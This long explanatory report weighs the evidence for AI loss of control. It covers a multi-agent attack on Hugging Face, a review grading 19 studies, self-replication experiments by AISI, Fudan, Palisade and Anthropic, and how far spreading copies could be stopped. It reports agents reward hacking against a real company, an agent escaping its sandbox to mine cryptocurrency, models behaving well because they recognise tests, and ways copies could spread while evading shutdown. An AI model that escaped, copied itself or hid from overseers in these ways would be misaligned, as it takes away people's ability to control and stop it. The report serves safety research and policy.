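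This criticism was published a year before the Hugging Face attack, but it applies to much of what people have written about the attack. Wijk and colleagues worked mainly with transcripts of agents that had used the message board, so their findings describe those agents and not the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. They could not run the prototype again, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, so nobody can replay that attack as AISI replayed its own. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. The broad facts of the attack don't depend on the model's interpretation, but claims about why the agents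 acted as they did partly do.

AISI's replay answers several of the criticisms by changing one thing at a time, repeating each condition and comparing models from two companies. "Motivated reasoning" is a human term, but here it describes a pattern in which the bad arguments all favoured carrying on. Other people could check that by counting the arguments, without deciding whether Mythos 5 wanted anything.

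Mistakes of the kind that Summerfield and colleagues describe can also make a system look safer than it is. In July Anthropic treated its models' statements that they were in a simulation as evidence of what they believed, but in September it said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Anthropic had also been encouraged that the internal research model, the most recent of the three, stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran that incident from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so the single case in which it stopped was probably luck.

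### Grading the studies

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 recent studies for weaknesses of this kind. They looked for evidence of eight properties that, according to existing threat models, would contribute to a loss of control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

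The researchers rated a study "speculative" if it had a serious failure on any point, regardless of its results. A study with lesser problems could make a property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", and only a study that did well on most points could make one "highly" plausible or implausible. The researchers then combined the studies of each property into one rating.

| Property | What it means | Rating |
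|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to reach a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Getting a high score without doing what the score should measure | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals with little supervision | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing what people think or do | Weakly plausible |
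| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or alteration | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Self-replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". They mean that evidence for it exists but has significant flaws, not that its probability is low. Their main criticism is that none of the 19 studies gives good grounds for expecting the same results in the real world. They add that there may be no responsible way to fix this for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of whether a model would escape and spread is to give it a real chance to do so.

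Uuk and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face arguably met this definition, which is much weaker than one requiring that people can no longer stop the system. The researchers' conclusion is modest, though three of the six, including Uuk, list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation, which might lead critics to expect them to overstate the danger. They also point out that they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

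The ratings cover models released up to mid-2025, and some already look outdated. The review found more evidence against situational awareness than for it, though scoring the same studies more generously would have reversed that rating. GPT-6 Astra has since recognised fabricated results in most of AISI's exercises. The Hugging Face attack was large-scale reward hacking against a real company, a realism the earlier experiments lacked. The incidents provide much less evidence about self-preservation, because investigators traced the attacks to the models' tasks.

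### What would settle the argument

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including the "motives" behind them, according to The Decoder. A motive here means whatever explains how a system's behaviour changes with its circumstances, whether or not it involves a feeling. Researchers can therefore investigate motives by changing the circumstances and observing how the system responds.

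If negligence is the main explanation for attacks on outsiders, they should become rare now that companies have started to isolate and monitor their tests, and they should stay rare among the millions of agents that customers use. Repeated cases of agents bypassing strong safeguards, or attacking outsiders during ordinary work, would be strong evidence against this explanation.

Only a developer can run the experiment needed to test Misra's explanation. The developer would train two versions of a model that differ only in whether training rewarded communication between agents, then give both impossible tasks. If only the version rewarded for communication set up message boards, Misra would be right about the cause, and the developer would know what to change. The developer could also give the same agents tasks they can solve, or full marks for reporting that a task is impossible, to see how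 much of the behaviour comes from pressure to finish.

The improvement in newer Claude models is harder to check, because a model that recognises a test can behave well just to pass it. Records of real use are better evidence, if the company publishes how many runs it searched and lets outsiders examine them. If the newer models also behave well in real use, over enough runs in which they had a real opportunity to do harm, training can remove the tendency, and the 60% for Mythos 5 will have been a poor guide to how its successors behave.

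Testing whether a system has an agenda of its own could be simpler. Researchers could interrupt an agent in the middle of an attack and tell it that it has already passed or that the task is cancelled. An agent that was only pursuing the task recklessly should then stop, because it has nothing left to gain. If the agent kept collecting passwords, money or computing power, and other teams could reliably reproduce the result, that would be evidence of an agenda of its own, which investigators have not found in any of these incidents.

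## Can an AI system copy itself and keep running on its own?

An agent doesn't need an agenda of its own to spread, because a person can tell it to. It does need the ability, which is easier to test than motive. Researchers can put a model on an isolated network, instruct it to copy itself and watch what happens. Several groups have done this since late 2024, and their conclusions seem contradictory. Researchers in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed a red line, but a few months later British government researchers tested stronger models and saw no credible threat. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the groups tested different parts of the ability.

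### Four abilities in one

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI published the British tests in April 2025 under the name *RepliBench*. The 86 tasks, in 20 families, divide self-replication into four parts:

- *Obtaining resources*: getting money and computing power, for example by renting a server.
- *Obtaining weights*: copying the model's weights out of wherever its developer keeps them.
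- *Copying onto computers*: installing the weights and the agent's software on a new machine and starting them.
- *Persisting*: keeping the copy running for a long time.

The difficulty of each part depends on the model. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can easily obtain the weights, but a commercial model would have to get its weights out of a company that guards them.

Black and colleagues tested five leading models. None posed a credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the tasks it requires and were improving rapidly. They could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights out of lightly protected systems. They struggled to set up copies robust enough to last and to pass the identity checks that some providers require. METR had doubted that such checks would stop a competent agent.

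The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families. This is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of its tries has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. Whether it is too generous depends on the task, because an agent can easily repeat a failed installation, but a provider may block it after one failed identity check.

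AISI described the same pattern in a summary covering seven models. The models did well at obtaining computing power but badly at copying themselves onto it and keeping their access. One of the harder tasks, Recursive Replication, required an agent to set up a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy had to be able to do the same. AISI also warned that a model that succeeded at every component might still fail at the full replication process.

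If replication takes ten steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the attempt, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about one time in ten. At 95% per step it will succeed about six times in ten, and at 99% about nine times in ten. A model can therefore be fairly reliable at each step and still usually fail at the whole task. A fairly small gain in that reliability can make it usually succeed, so a low score on the whole task is weak evidence that scores will stay low for long.

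In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the institute said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. It still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed.

### Models with instructions to copy themselves

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that they had told two open-weight models to replicate themselves and then let them work without intervening. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters (weights), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion. Llama produced a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials and Qwen in 90%.

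OpenAI and Google had tested more advanced models and reported that those models were far from being able to replicate themselves. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a review of the Fudan study, says the Fudan researchers "succeeded where OpenAI failed" and asks how much the software around a model contributes to the result. A capable model can fail a test because its agent software is poor, which is a reason to distrust reassuring results. The review also notes gaps in the statistics. With ten trials for each model, five successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%.

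The same review concluded that the Fudan system fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication, although it copied its weights and agent software and adapted when something went wrong. The models already had access to their weights and to a computer that could run them, and nobody was trying to stop them. They showed the third of RepliBench's four abilities, copying onto computers, in easy conditions. AISI reached its more cautious conclusion by considering all four.

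The Fudan group extended its tests in 2025 to 32 AI systems, and 11 of them copied themselves. The smallest successful models had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Models that were more capable overall tended to be better at copying themselves. The group also reported cases in which a model copied itself without being explicitly told to. This is more worrying than a high success rate on request, but a few cases don't show how often it would happen.

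In a 2025 study, updated in 2026, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave 21 AI models realistic jobs, such as keeping an online service running as demand rose and fell. Starting more copies of itself was one way for a model to do the job. Some situations added pressure, such as a threat to shut the agent down. The researchers counted how often models made more copies than the job needed and how many extra copies they made. In the first version of the study, more than half of the models exceeded the researchers' threshold for risk.

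This is better evidence of what models tend to do than a test in which the model follows an order to replicate. But the copies stayed inside a system that its operator had set up to allow them, so the operator could shut them all down. A model that starts too many copies there wastes its owner's money. The study gives some reason to expect unwanted copying in ordinary work, but not to expect models to break into somebody else's computer to do it.

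### Planted flaws and borrowed weights

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, extended earlier tests by requiring models to break into a machine before copying anything to it. Its researchers placed models in a controlled network and told them to find and exploit a flaw in another machine, copy over everything needed to run a model, and start the copy. The copy could then attack the next machine.

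The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81% of attempts. Within 12 months, the success rate had risen from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered the speed of this change the real news.

The Slop, a news site, explains that the researchers asked Claude and GPT to install a Qwen model rather than copy themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish these models' weights. Only Alibaba's Qwen models copied their own weights. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of attempts. If self-replication means setting up a working copy of *itself*, the 33% result is an example of it, unlike the 81% result.

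A skilled model that installs a less skilled one can start a chain of copies, but the chain may not continue. Suppose Claude installs Qwen3.6-27B on a second machine, and Qwen then has to make the next copy. Claude succeeds 81% of the time and Qwen 33%, so both steps succeed about 27% of the time if neither model gets a second try. Each further step reduces that chance to about a third of what it was.

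The 81% is still a useful warning about commercial models. Claude would need much the same skills to install its own weights as to install Qwen's, but it had no access to its own. The barrier to replication for such models is therefore increasingly their developers' security rather than their own lack of skill.

A chain can also get further than these rates suggest, because an agent may try more than once. *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks. Here's What the Data Actually Shows* (2026) describes a Palisade run in which a Qwen agent moved between servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. The researchers then stopped it.

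The researchers had planted flaws in all the target machines. According to Live in the Future, the machines also had processors powerful enough to run the copied model, which most computers an attacker comes across do not. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in breaking into systems to test their security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research valuable but said, in remarks quoted by Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, that the results might look "far less scary" in a company with even moderate monitoring.

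Monitoring matters because failed attempts leave traces. A model that succeeds a third of the time fails twice for each success, and on a real network any of those failures could alert somebody. In a test without monitoring, the model only loses time when it fails.

On the other hand, real networks contain many flaws that nobody planted. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built an experimental worm that plans a separate attack on each machine it encounters. Earlier worms such as WannaCry depended on flaws chosen in advance, so administrators could stop them by fixing those flaws. The Toronto worm spread through a test network of Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices, and no single fix would have protected them all.

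This worm also runs open-weight models on the machines it captures and uses them to plan further attacks. It can therefore get computing power as it spreads, instead of depending on a server that its author pays for, but it still needs to capture some machines that can run a useful model.

### How much computer does a copy need?

If John Thickstun is right that the best models need massive data centres, a model could have every skill that RepliBench tests and still have very few places where it could run. Other sceptics add that models are too large to move efficiently.

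The minimum memory a model needs is easy to estimate:

gigabytes of memory ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. Rounding each one to four bits lets a model run on a smaller machine but reduces its quality somewhat. The table gives rough figures for models compressed this way and sent over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second.

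| Parameters | Memory for the weights | Time to send a copy | Type of machine that could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes | A good laptop |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | A powerful gaming computer |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 11 hours | A server with eight data-centre processors |

Moving a model is therefore inconvenient but not very difficult. Even the trillion-parameter model could be sent over the internet overnight, although a transfer of that size might attract attention.

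Running a copy is harder, but it doesn't take a whole data centre. Companies need huge data centres to train models and to serve millions of customers at once, while a copy serving only itself could fit on one powerful server. Thickstun's objection is still strong for models of this size, because such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, most are in professionally run buildings, and their owners are likely to notice unauthorised use.

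It is much weaker for small models, because many people own the kind of gaming computer METR pointed to. But small models are also less capable, so a model that can run almost anywhere may not be good enough at copying itself onto other computers.

People can also divide a model between machines that are individually too weak to run it. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer does arithmetic on the output of the one before. One computer can hold the first few layers and pass its results to a second computer that holds the next few, and so on, so each computer needs only enough memory for its own layers. The computers have to repeat the whole process for each new token, so slow processors and the delays in sending data between them make the model run much more slowly.

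### Anthropic's television boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic studied how far a replicating system could get with small models and with models split across several machines. They reported the results on 12 October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a month after Amodei warned about a persistent botnet. The study contains three demonstrations, which news reports often treated as one.

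*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a team that bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each, or about $825 in total, connected them, and ran a version of Google's Gemma on them. The model has 26 billion parameters but uses only about four billion of them for any one token, which reduces the computation needed. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly 18 English words a minute, so a 300-word answer would take 17 minutes. The demonstration shows that a model of this size can run without a data centre, but much more slowly.

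In another test, Zhou and Freeman had Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, try to get a language model running on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. They see this flexibility as an advantage over ordinary malware, whose author has to prepare it for each kind of device. According to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), Qwen installed Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, so here too the agent was not copying itself.

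When agents could use information from earlier attempts, Qwen's success rate rose from about 45% in early generations to 84% in later ones. Only the information that agents passed on changed, not the weights, so this is an example of the variation through stored memories that Hendrycks's argument about natural selection requires. The agents learned only how to install software, and nothing suggests that they became harder to remove.

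Advice from Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, made no measurable difference to Qwen's success. Qwen may already have been able to identify the right steps but not carry them out, or it may have been unable to make good use of the advice. Consulting a stronger model does not automatically turn a weak model on a cheap device into a strong agent.

The third demonstration tested whether a model could spread across a network of eight emulated Android devices, which are software imitations of real ones. A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 30% to nearly 100%. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The devices accepted commands without any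 proof of identity, so Zhou and Freeman treated the results as an upper bound. The agents also had explicit instructions to spread.

The test's assumption that cheap television boxes are poorly secured is realistic, since criminals have built botnets out of more than a million of them. But many connected devices require a password or sit behind a router that blocks outside connections, and the test could not show how GLM-5.2 would have handled those.

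Critics also object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). They conclude that the experiments do not show self-replication, which is correct under the definition used here. In a complete demonstration, a model running on captured devices would find another device, install itself there and leave a copy able to repeat the process. Anthropic showed that a small model can run on cheap devices, that another small model can set such devices up, and that a larger model can spread through a network of them. Nobody combined the three, and Anthropic writes in its post, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

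Zhou and Freeman estimated that preparing devices would take 28–51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71–150 hours with the larger Gemma model. At 0.39 tokens a second, Gemma would write only about 100,000 tokens in 71 hours. They expected the number of copies to double over days, whereas a traditional worm's might double in minutes.

It would also be unreliable. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps, but they made mistakes when they had to complete the whole sequence. Saxton put a version of Gemma with one billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls part of his house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could operate. It followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. The trial lasted one evening and used a model far smaller than any of Anthropic's agents, but it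 shows that a model can fit on a device and still be unreliable.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and that small self-replicating models that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. The first forecast is plausible because small models have repeatedly caught up with older large ones, and it will soon be easy to check by giving new small models the tests GLM-5.2 took. The second requires more than matching GLM-5.2, which had only shown that it could spread among unsecured devices while running on better hardware than those devices had. A small model that passed the same test might still be unable to get past ordinary security.

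The researchers also suggested that small replicators might spread to stronger machines, including processors in data centres. A population could begin on television boxes, capture a few good servers, and download a larger open-weight model that would make it more capable. This is the best reply to Thickstun, because it would not matter that the first copies were too weak to do much. But those copies would have to break into better-guarded machines while they were still weak. Palisade's targets had suitable processors and planted security flaws, so its results do not show that a small model could break into the machines of a competent data-centre operator.

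Security specialists disagreed about how much the study mattered. Ciaran Martin called it an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise ways to take over devices, and thought that an AI system spreading without any central service might be hard to contain.

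Martin is right that nothing in the study requires an emergency response, but running the model was the least worrying of the three demonstrations. The setup of unfamiliar hardware and the Toronto worm's tailored attacks better support Li's concern. Jessica Ji, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, thought it reasonable to consider autonomous spread after the summer's incidents, but warned against treating it as a prediction. She said of its likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

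### Copies that carry no weights

An agent may be able to replicate without taking a model with it. Agent software is often free to download, and what distinguishes one agent from another can fit in a few small text files, which might contain its instructions, notes on what it has done, and the passwords it uses. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that became popular in early 2026, keeps its instructions and memory in files like these.

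Copying such an agent is easy. The agent, or a person, puts the text files on another machine, installs the same software and connects it to a model over the internet. The new agent starts with the same instructions and memories and can continue the same work. If the files total 50 kilobytes, the compressed weights of a nine-billion-parameter model are about 90,000 times as large. The program that testers built around GPT-4 in 2023 was this type of agent.

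Thickstun's objection does not apply here. The agent still depends on a data centre, but the data centre already runs the model for paying customers, and the agent only has to become one of them. A television box that could barely run a tiny model could send requests to one of the best models in the world, so the copy loses no ability by moving to a cheap device.

An agent that uses a model run by a company is more capable but less independent, because the company can close the agent's account and stop every copy that uses it. The agent might get around this by collecting stolen accounts from many customers or switching between companies. It could also use companies that rent out open-weight models. The original developer could not stop it then, but the company running the model still could.

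Replicating agents could therefore take several forms:

| What each copy carries | What it needs to keep working | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Text files and agent software | Access to a model service | The company running the model |
| Text files, plus a program that downloads open weights | A website offering the weights, then a machine able to run them | The website at first, then only the machine's owner or host |
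| Text files and weights | A machine able to run them | The machine's owner or host |

An agent could move between these forms. It might spread as text, use a commercial model, which has skills that small models lack, to break into a powerful machine, and then install open weights there so that it no longer needed the company. No experiment by Palisade or Anthropic combined the forms in this way, but Claude's 81% success rate at installing Qwen suggests that the installation step would be feasible against a weak target.

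Text can also spread among agents that people are already running. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed in a test that a message could make AI email assistants pass it on to other assistants. The message spread through other people's agents, but no AI system set up a new copy of itself, so this was not self-replication in the sense used here. A company could stop the spread by fixing the flaw in its assistants, without having to find any hidden computers.

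### How long a copy would last

Persisting is the least tested of RepliBench's four abilities. Most of the experiments showed only that a copy could start or reach another machine.

| Experiment | What researchers told the models | Obstacles | What the models copied | What happened to the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan | To replicate | None to break through | Their own weights | They started and worked |
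| Shanghai AI Laboratory | To do a job in which copying could help | None, since copying was available | Their own agent | The operator kept control of them |
| Palisade | To break in and install a model | Planted flaws | Qwen: its own weights; Claude and GPT: Qwen's | They could attack further machines until researchers stopped them |
| Zhou and Freeman | To spread | No authentication | Another model | They reached up to eight emulated devices |

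A copy that has to survive for months faces different problems. Rent on a server is due every month, computers restart, software updates change the settings a copy depends on, and people throw away old television boxes. Mirai ran only in a device's temporary memory, so restarting the device removed it, but it often returned within minutes because other infected machines were still scanning for vulnerable devices. A slow AI replicator would take longer to return, and if it kept its gigabytes of weights only in temporary memory, it would have to download them again each time.

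Copies running on hijacked devices would not need to pay for computing power, so they could skip the large-scale fraud step that METR describes, as long as they could run on slow machines and nobody noticed the heat, noise or network traffic.

There is some evidence that an agent might seek income without being asked. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers in China linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and, without permission, mined cryptocurrency, which means using computers to earn digital money. This is a single case, and an agent that mines on its developer's machines is not yet covering its own costs. But mining could bring in money on machines whose electricity someone else pays for.

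Researchers could test persistence directly by leaving agents in a large closed network for several weeks, with ordinary restarts, updates and maintenance, and counting how many copies still worked at the end. They could then repeat the test with administrators who look for the copies and try to remove them. If the copies survived only the first test, they could keep themselves running only while nobody was trying hard to stop them.

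## Could a spreading population of AI systems be stopped, and how much harm could it do?

Administrators who hunt for copies will win if they remove them faster than the copies multiply. Let b be the number of new working copies that each copy sets up per day, and d the rate of removal, so that a copy lasts 1/d days on average. If both rates stay constant, a population that starts with N₀ copies will after t days number

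N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t).

The population grows only if the average copy sets up more than one successor before somebody removes it (b > d). Epidemiologists use the same condition to tell whether an outbreak will spread.

### An illustration with Anthropic's figures

Red Code reports Anthropic's estimate of 28–51 hours to prepare a device with a small Qwen model, which can give a rough idea of b. Suppose that a copy attempts a new set-up every 40 hours and succeeds 84% of the time, as Qwen did in later runs. Then b is 24/40 × 0.84, or about 0.5 a day, and with no removals the population would double every 33 hours. If defenders removed each copy after two days on average, d would also be 0.5 and growth would stop. If removal took three days on average, a thousand copies would become about 150,000 in a month, but if it took one day, they would be gone well before the month ended.

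This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes the agent works without pause, always has another device to attack, and can install itself as reliably as Qwen installed a different model.

A population grows much more slowly if each copy needs several devices. Anthropic ran its larger Gemma model on 15 television boxes. If a copy needs 15 devices and prepares them one after another, b falls to about 0.03 a day, and removing each copy within a month is enough to stop growth. If losing any one box also stops the copy, and boxes last L days on average, the copy will last only about L/15 days. Each box would then have to last 450 days on average for the population to hold steady. Spare boxes would make a copy less fragile, but it would have to capture those too.

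Chance matters while the population is small. If copying and removal happen at random and the copying rate b is larger than the removal rate d, the probability that one copy's descendants eventually die out is d/b. With b at 0.5 per day and removal after four days on average, a single escaped copy has an even chance of leaving no lasting population. Ten copies that escape separately have about one chance in a thousand of all dying out.

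The formula cannot hold for long, because at b = 0.5 and with no removals a single copy would have more descendants within seven weeks than there are people on Earth. The copies would run out of easy targets before then. A common correction multiplies b by (1 − N/K), where K is the number of devices that the copies could reach and use. The population then levels off at K(1 − d/b). With b still at 0.5, a million suitable devices and removal after four days, it levels off at half a million. Manufacturers can lower that number by securing devices, which reduces K, even if nobody removes copies faster.

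Both rates would also change as the two sides learned. Before Anthropic's agents shared notes, Qwen's success rate was about 45%. At that rate, defenders would have 3.7 days to remove a copy instead of two. Similarly, once one administrator has identified a copy, thousands of others can search for the same files, so d may rise sharply everywhere at once.

### How long earlier worms lasted

Two days would be very quick compared with ordinary malware. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had issued a fix for the weakness it exploited, and still infected around ten million Windows computers. The infected machines checked a new set of web addresses each day for instructions. In February 2009 Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a coalition, which worked out the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them.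 This largely kept the worm's creators from using the infected machines.

It did not clean the machines. Six years later nearly a million were still infected, although the criminals had abandoned them. A fall from ten million to one million in six years gives a d of about 0.001 a day, some 500 times slower than the illustration requires. Part of that decline probably came from people throwing away old computers.

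Nobody was in a hurry to remove Conficker because it was doing little damage by then. People would work much harder to remove a destructive population of AI systems, so the copies that cause the least trouble are the most likely to survive for years.

Defenders have had mixed results with other malware.

| Malware | What worked | Time from first appearance | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus (2011) | Police and security companies took over its network | Nearly three years | Infected computers, cut off from the criminals, which owners still had to clean |
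| Emotet (2014) | Police seized its servers and used them to delete it from infected computers | More than six years | Enough of the criminal operation to bring it back within ten months |
| Mirai (2016) | The FBI identified its three authors, who pleaded guilty | About 16 months | Its published source code, from which criminals still build new botnets |
| WannaCry (2017) | A researcher registered a web address that turned out to work as an off switch | Hours | Versions that went on infecting unprotected computers |

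An AI replicator would weaken some of these defences. Cutting Conficker off from its authors made it almost useless to them, but an agent that carries its own model can act without orders. Fixing one weakness would not stop an adaptable worm like that of Guan and colleagues. Anthropic also warned that there would be "no centralized point to shut off", as quoted in CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026).

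The lack of a central point of control would be a serious obstacle to stopping a spreading population of AI systems, but police have overcome this obstacle before. The infected computers in the GameOver Zeus botnet passed orders to one another, and investigators took over the network by exploiting the fixed rules those computers followed. An AI agent that can change its own behaviour might be harder to mislead.

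Other differences favour defenders. The Slammer worm of January 2003 was 376 bytes long and reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, too fast for anybody to react. The compressed weights of a nine-billion-parameter model are about 12 million times as large. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects the number of copies to take days to double. An expert quoted by Live Science pointed out that a large model would look suspicious crossing a monitored company network. But the weights of a small model take up no more space than a film, and hardly anyone monitors a home network. Internet providers are better placed to notice a television box that sends out several gigabytes and then computes around the clock, and they could disconnect it. Researchers could also set up decoy devices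 to capture copies and learn what to look for.

### Measures of last resort

If ordinary defences failed, a government might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States might carry out worldwide, alone and at short notice. The scenario is a rogue AI that has already spread around the globe and is about to cause a catastrophe.

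The most violent option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics on the ground, but the pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50–100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls weakens it tenfold. The data centres might therefore survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this would be viable.

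Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate, but it wouldn't delete any of them. It would also disrupt payments, traffic control and the work of the people trying to remove them. Vermeer thinks the most practical target might be the directory that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of it, nine of them based in the United States. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could keep its own list of numbers. The internet has too many physical connections to cut them all, including more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, but disabling the 10–20 largest exchanges and the main cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

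The remaining option is to release other software against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power it needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would track it down and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative. The hunter/killer AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computers wherever it could. But people might also be unable to control a hunter/killer AI that was independent enough to succeed.

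Welchia, a worm released in August 2003, was a crude attempt to use one self-spreading program against another. It removed the Blaster worm from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's fix, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to help.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He was considering an extreme opponent, and he deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting the power to a data centre, which he said are probably critical to any overall strategy. A population running on television boxes would give defenders time to use these measures. Planning also matters because cooperation can take time to arrange. The coalition against Conficker needed organisations in many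 countries to work together and took about three months to form.

A government would also have to identify what was attacking it. In the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. An adviser who wrongly blamed China, for example, might recommend retaliation against a country whose help the United States needed to remove the AI copies.

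### From nuisance to extinction

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse. It adds that researchers have described only "in broad strokes" how loss of control could lead to catastrophe. Each greater level of harm requires more than successful spread.

Even if only some copies survived, they would be a lasting *nuisance*. They would slow down devices, run up electricity bills and take up administrators' time, as old computer worms still do.

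To cause *billions in damage*, the copies or whoever directs them would have to do something costly, such as stealing money or destroying data, on computers that businesses depend on. Attackers have already caused this much damage without AI. In June 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, malware that spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and wrecked computers at companies around the world. The usual estimate of the cost is $10 billion. NotPetya did most of its damage within hours, so harm on this scale does not require persistence. A persistent population could keep attacking, but its victims would meanwhile be restoring their data and improving their defences.

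*Failure of infrastructure* would require attackers to gain access to the systems that control power, water or payments. These systems differ between operators, and some have no connection to the internet. The attackers would need to disable many of them at once and then prevent people from restoring service. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand at the substations. To cause a blackout lasting weeks, attackers would need to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or strike again faster than engineers could make repairs.

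A population of copies would also be cutting off its own electricity, so a system trying to survive would have a reason not to do this. A reckless system, or a person using one as a weapon, might do it anyway.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, Vermeer and two RAND colleagues studied whether an AI could kill every human being. He explained in Scientific American that they did not ask whether it would try. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate, and found that extinction would be very hard to achieve but not impossible. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that pandemics are a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change.

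The main obstacle is that people are numerous and live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, many of them in remote places, and an AI would have to find and kill them too. The researchers concluded that it would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
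- the ability to enlist people's help and hide what it was doing;
- a way to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it.

An AI would not gain any of these by copying itself to a million computers. The last is probably the hardest to obtain, because power stations need fuel and repairs, processors wear out, and today's robots could not replace the people who make new processors. An AI that depended on human technicians would stop working before it could kill all the survivors. An AI that was not trying to survive might still start a pandemic, but it could not make sure that everyone died.

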